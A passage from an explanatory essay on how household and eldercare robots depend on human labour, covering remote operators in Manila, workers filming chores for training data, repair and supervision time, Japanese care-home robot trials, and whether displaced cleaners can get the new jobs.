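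A robot's speed matters too, because a slow robot needs help for longer on each chore. In *I hired a humanoid robot to help clean my home*, Lim (2026) tried X Square Robot's service in Shenzhen, and the robot took nearly nine minutes to fold and stack a pair of trousers. At that speed, it would finish about seven pairs an hour. If a person could do each pair in one minute, the robot would save labour only if it needed less than about seven minutes of help during that hour.

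The robot came with two people, an engineer and a housekeeper called Aunty Tan. While the robot tidied the living room, she washed the dishes, scrubbed the toilet, mopped the floor and folded the laundry that the robot had left unfolded. Customers pay the same price with or without the robot, because the company wants data from real homes. So far the robot has added an engineer to the visit without replacing the housekeeper.

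Repairs and deliveries also take human time. Just Tech's *Behind the Curtain*, based on a year of research in a robotics lab, describes repairs that often took several people from days to two weeks. Commercial robots should break down less often than experimental ones. But if two technicians each spent ten hours on a robot after every 300 hours of work, that would add four minutes of labour per robot hour, almost as much as Weave's remote specialists. Tau's robots arrive by minivan, and a driver who spent half an hour bringing two robots to a one-hour visit would add 15 minutes per robot hour. Little is known about what these drivers and technicians earn.

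### Migration without moving

An operator in Manila could steer a cleaning robot in San Francisco. At the wages reported there, an operator who steered one robot all day would cost less than $2 an hour, compared with at least $19 in San Francisco. A robot that needed constant help might then be cheap enough to compete with a cleaner who charges $40 an hour. Cleaners could therefore lose work long before robots can clean by themselves, and companies would have less reason to reduce the help their robots need.

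Household robots are harder to operate from abroad because any delay in the connection makes them clumsier to steer, and some customers won't want a stranger in another country looking into their homes. But companies already use remote workers for difficult tasks. Just Tech notes that the self-driving car company Waymo has helpers in the Philippines who step in when a car can't handle a situation.

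The arrangement resembles migration, except that the worker stays in their own country. Manila Bulletin's *Transforming work* (2023) presents Astro Robotics, which employs the Manila operators, as sparing Filipinos a move to Japan. Human Progress' *Japanese convenience stores are hiring robots run by workers in the Philippines* reports that the company's founder told Rest of World the robots let companies offshore physical labour. It adds that Japan has been cautious about expanding immigration. Logic's *The Body Shop* describes remote-controlled robots as an extension of the outsourcing of office work that began in the 1980s.

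An operator in Manila can go home to her children after work. She doesn't have to borrow from a recruitment agency or live in her employer's house, as many migrant domestic workers do. But she earns a Philippine wage, so the company and its customers keep most of what she would have gained by moving. If she could have earned the same in a call centre, she gains little. The cleaner in San Francisco could lose much of her income, and so could a Filipina who would otherwise have gone abroad to clean.

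Robots can also make it easier to employ migrants. Wright, who researched Japanese care homes, suggests that robots may help foreign carers by reducing barriers of language and culture. Japanese carers told him that not knowing traditional songs was a key reason foreign carers weren't properly accepted, and a robot could lead the singing. He worries that employers would then treat care as less skilled work and make the jobs less secure.

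### Whether these jobs will last

Engineers can use recordings of operators' corrections to train the robots, so operators are helping to make themselves unnecessary. In June 2025, Telexistence announced that it was passing its operators' data to Physical Intelligence, with the aim of replacing manual remote control with fully autonomous operation. DigiconAsia reports that 1X hopes a new model will make NEO less reliant on operators, but that experts doubt home robots will soon work reliably on their own.

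The number of operators could still grow for some years:

operators at work = robots at work × human minutes per robot hour ÷ 60.

If robots go from needing 60 minutes of help an hour to needing five, a company must run twelve times as many robots to employ the same number of operators. Tau, which had eight robots in July, would need only 96. A company with a million robots would find it much harder to grow twelvefold. The number of operator jobs will therefore probably rise while household robots are rare, and may fall once the robots are common.

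Demand for filmed chores is even harder to predict. A Micro1 executive told Yang that robots probably need "billions of hours" of video. At the company's present rate, collecting one billion hours would take over 500 years, so either far more people will get this work or engineers will find ways to train robots with less video. Puneet Jindal, who runs a data company that films factory workers in India, expects three good years. He thinks better simulations or converted YouTube videos could replace the footage after that.

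The people who film know about the risk to their jobs. A tailor in Bengaluru told Newslaundry that the company had said a robot might one day do hers. She wasn't comfortable with that, but she was getting paid. Refusing would hardly protect her, since the company could film another tailor. Her hourly pay gives her no share of what the recordings earn later.

### Extra work for carers and owners

Robots also create tasks for people who already have other work. Wright saw this during seven months in a Japanese care home with 37 care staff and 80 residents. According to Allison's review of *Robots Won't Save Japan*, the home tried three robots for six weeks each: Hug, which lifts people; Paro, a cuddly robot seal; and Pepper, a humanoid that leads exercises. The director concluded that none saved enough labour.

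Asian Robotics Review's *Are Eldercare Robots Ineffective?* quotes Wright's observation that the robots "themselves required care". Staff had to move them, clean them, start them up, explain them to residents again and again, and put them away. Pushing machines around replaced some of the skilled work of talking to residents. Pepper seems to need similar help elsewhere. Gulf Today's *AI is coming for our aging parents ready or not* (2026) describes it leading an exercise class in Japan while a human handler did the same movements beside it.

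Wright told Danely, in *Relatives and Robots*, that staff rejected Hug, perhaps more firmly than the other robots. It should have been the most welcome, since over 80 percent of the carers reported back pain. But they wanted to care with their own hands, and one said the machine moved people "like a piece of luggage".

This was one care home, and six weeks is a short time to get used to a machine. The home's bad experience may not be typical, because other Japanese nursing homes with robots tended to keep their staff longer. Stanford University (2026) reports that robot adoption was associated with 28 percent more care workers and 39 percent more nurses, though some of these staff may have spent their time looking after the robots.

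The same home later adopted robot vacuums, which did the floor cleaning that the carers didn't want to do. This result is encouraging for household robots because most people don't feel obliged to mop by hand.

Owners of household robots take on tasks like the carers' but get no wage for them. In Lim's flat, the engineer helped the robot over a raised threshold, twice fixed a loose wire, sorted out its internet connection and pulled out a rubbish bag that had got stuck. An owner without an engineer would have to do all this, and wipe up the breadcrumbs the robot left on the table. Wright compares the carers' extra tasks with the sociologist Judy Wajcman's finding that people have to maintain and upgrade the digital devices that are supposed to save them work at home.

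Tau's customers don't have to maintain the robots, but an adult must stay home for the whole visit, which can now last three hours. Someone with a human cleaner can leave a key and go to work. For a customer who would otherwise be out, the robot might take up more time than it saves.

Owners also supply training data. According to eWeek's *1X’s $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026* (2026), NEO's early buyers will in effect help train later robots. They pay $20,000 for a robot that learns in their homes, whereas a New Yorker can be paid $20 an hour to film chores.

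### Who gets the new jobs

The argument that robots displace people holds only if the work robots create doesn't make up for what cleaners lose. So far, hardly any cleaner has lost hours to a robot, while Micro1 alone pays thousands of people. Whether the new work makes up for the lost work will matter once robots need less human help, and will then depend on whether displaced cleaners can get the jobs that remain.

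Filming is the easiest of these jobs for cleaners to get, because they don't have to learn a new trade. PYMNTS's *Why an AI Startup Is Cleaning Homes for Free* reports that Shift hires vetted cleaners, gives them cameras and pays for all of the cleaning in return for the footage. In India, Pronto (2026), an app for booking house help, says its workers have begun to earn more by wearing cameras in homes where the customer agrees, though it gives no figures. Filming may also be the first of the new jobs to disappear.

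A cleaner might also make a good operator, because she knows where grease collects and which surfaces scratch. She could do the work sitting down and away from bleach. But she would need a work permit and a clean background check, and the job might be based overseas, in Manila for example. Repairing robots takes technical training, which she probably couldn't afford while she was losing clients.

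The new work may also pay her less. If she lost 12 hours of cleaning a week at $40 an hour, she would lose $480, and ten hours of filming at $20 an hour would replace only $200. The assumption that new jobs won't make up the loss therefore looks fairly strong for cleaners in rich countries. It is weaker for a house helper in Chennai, who is unlikely to lose work to a robot soon and may be able to earn extra money by training one.
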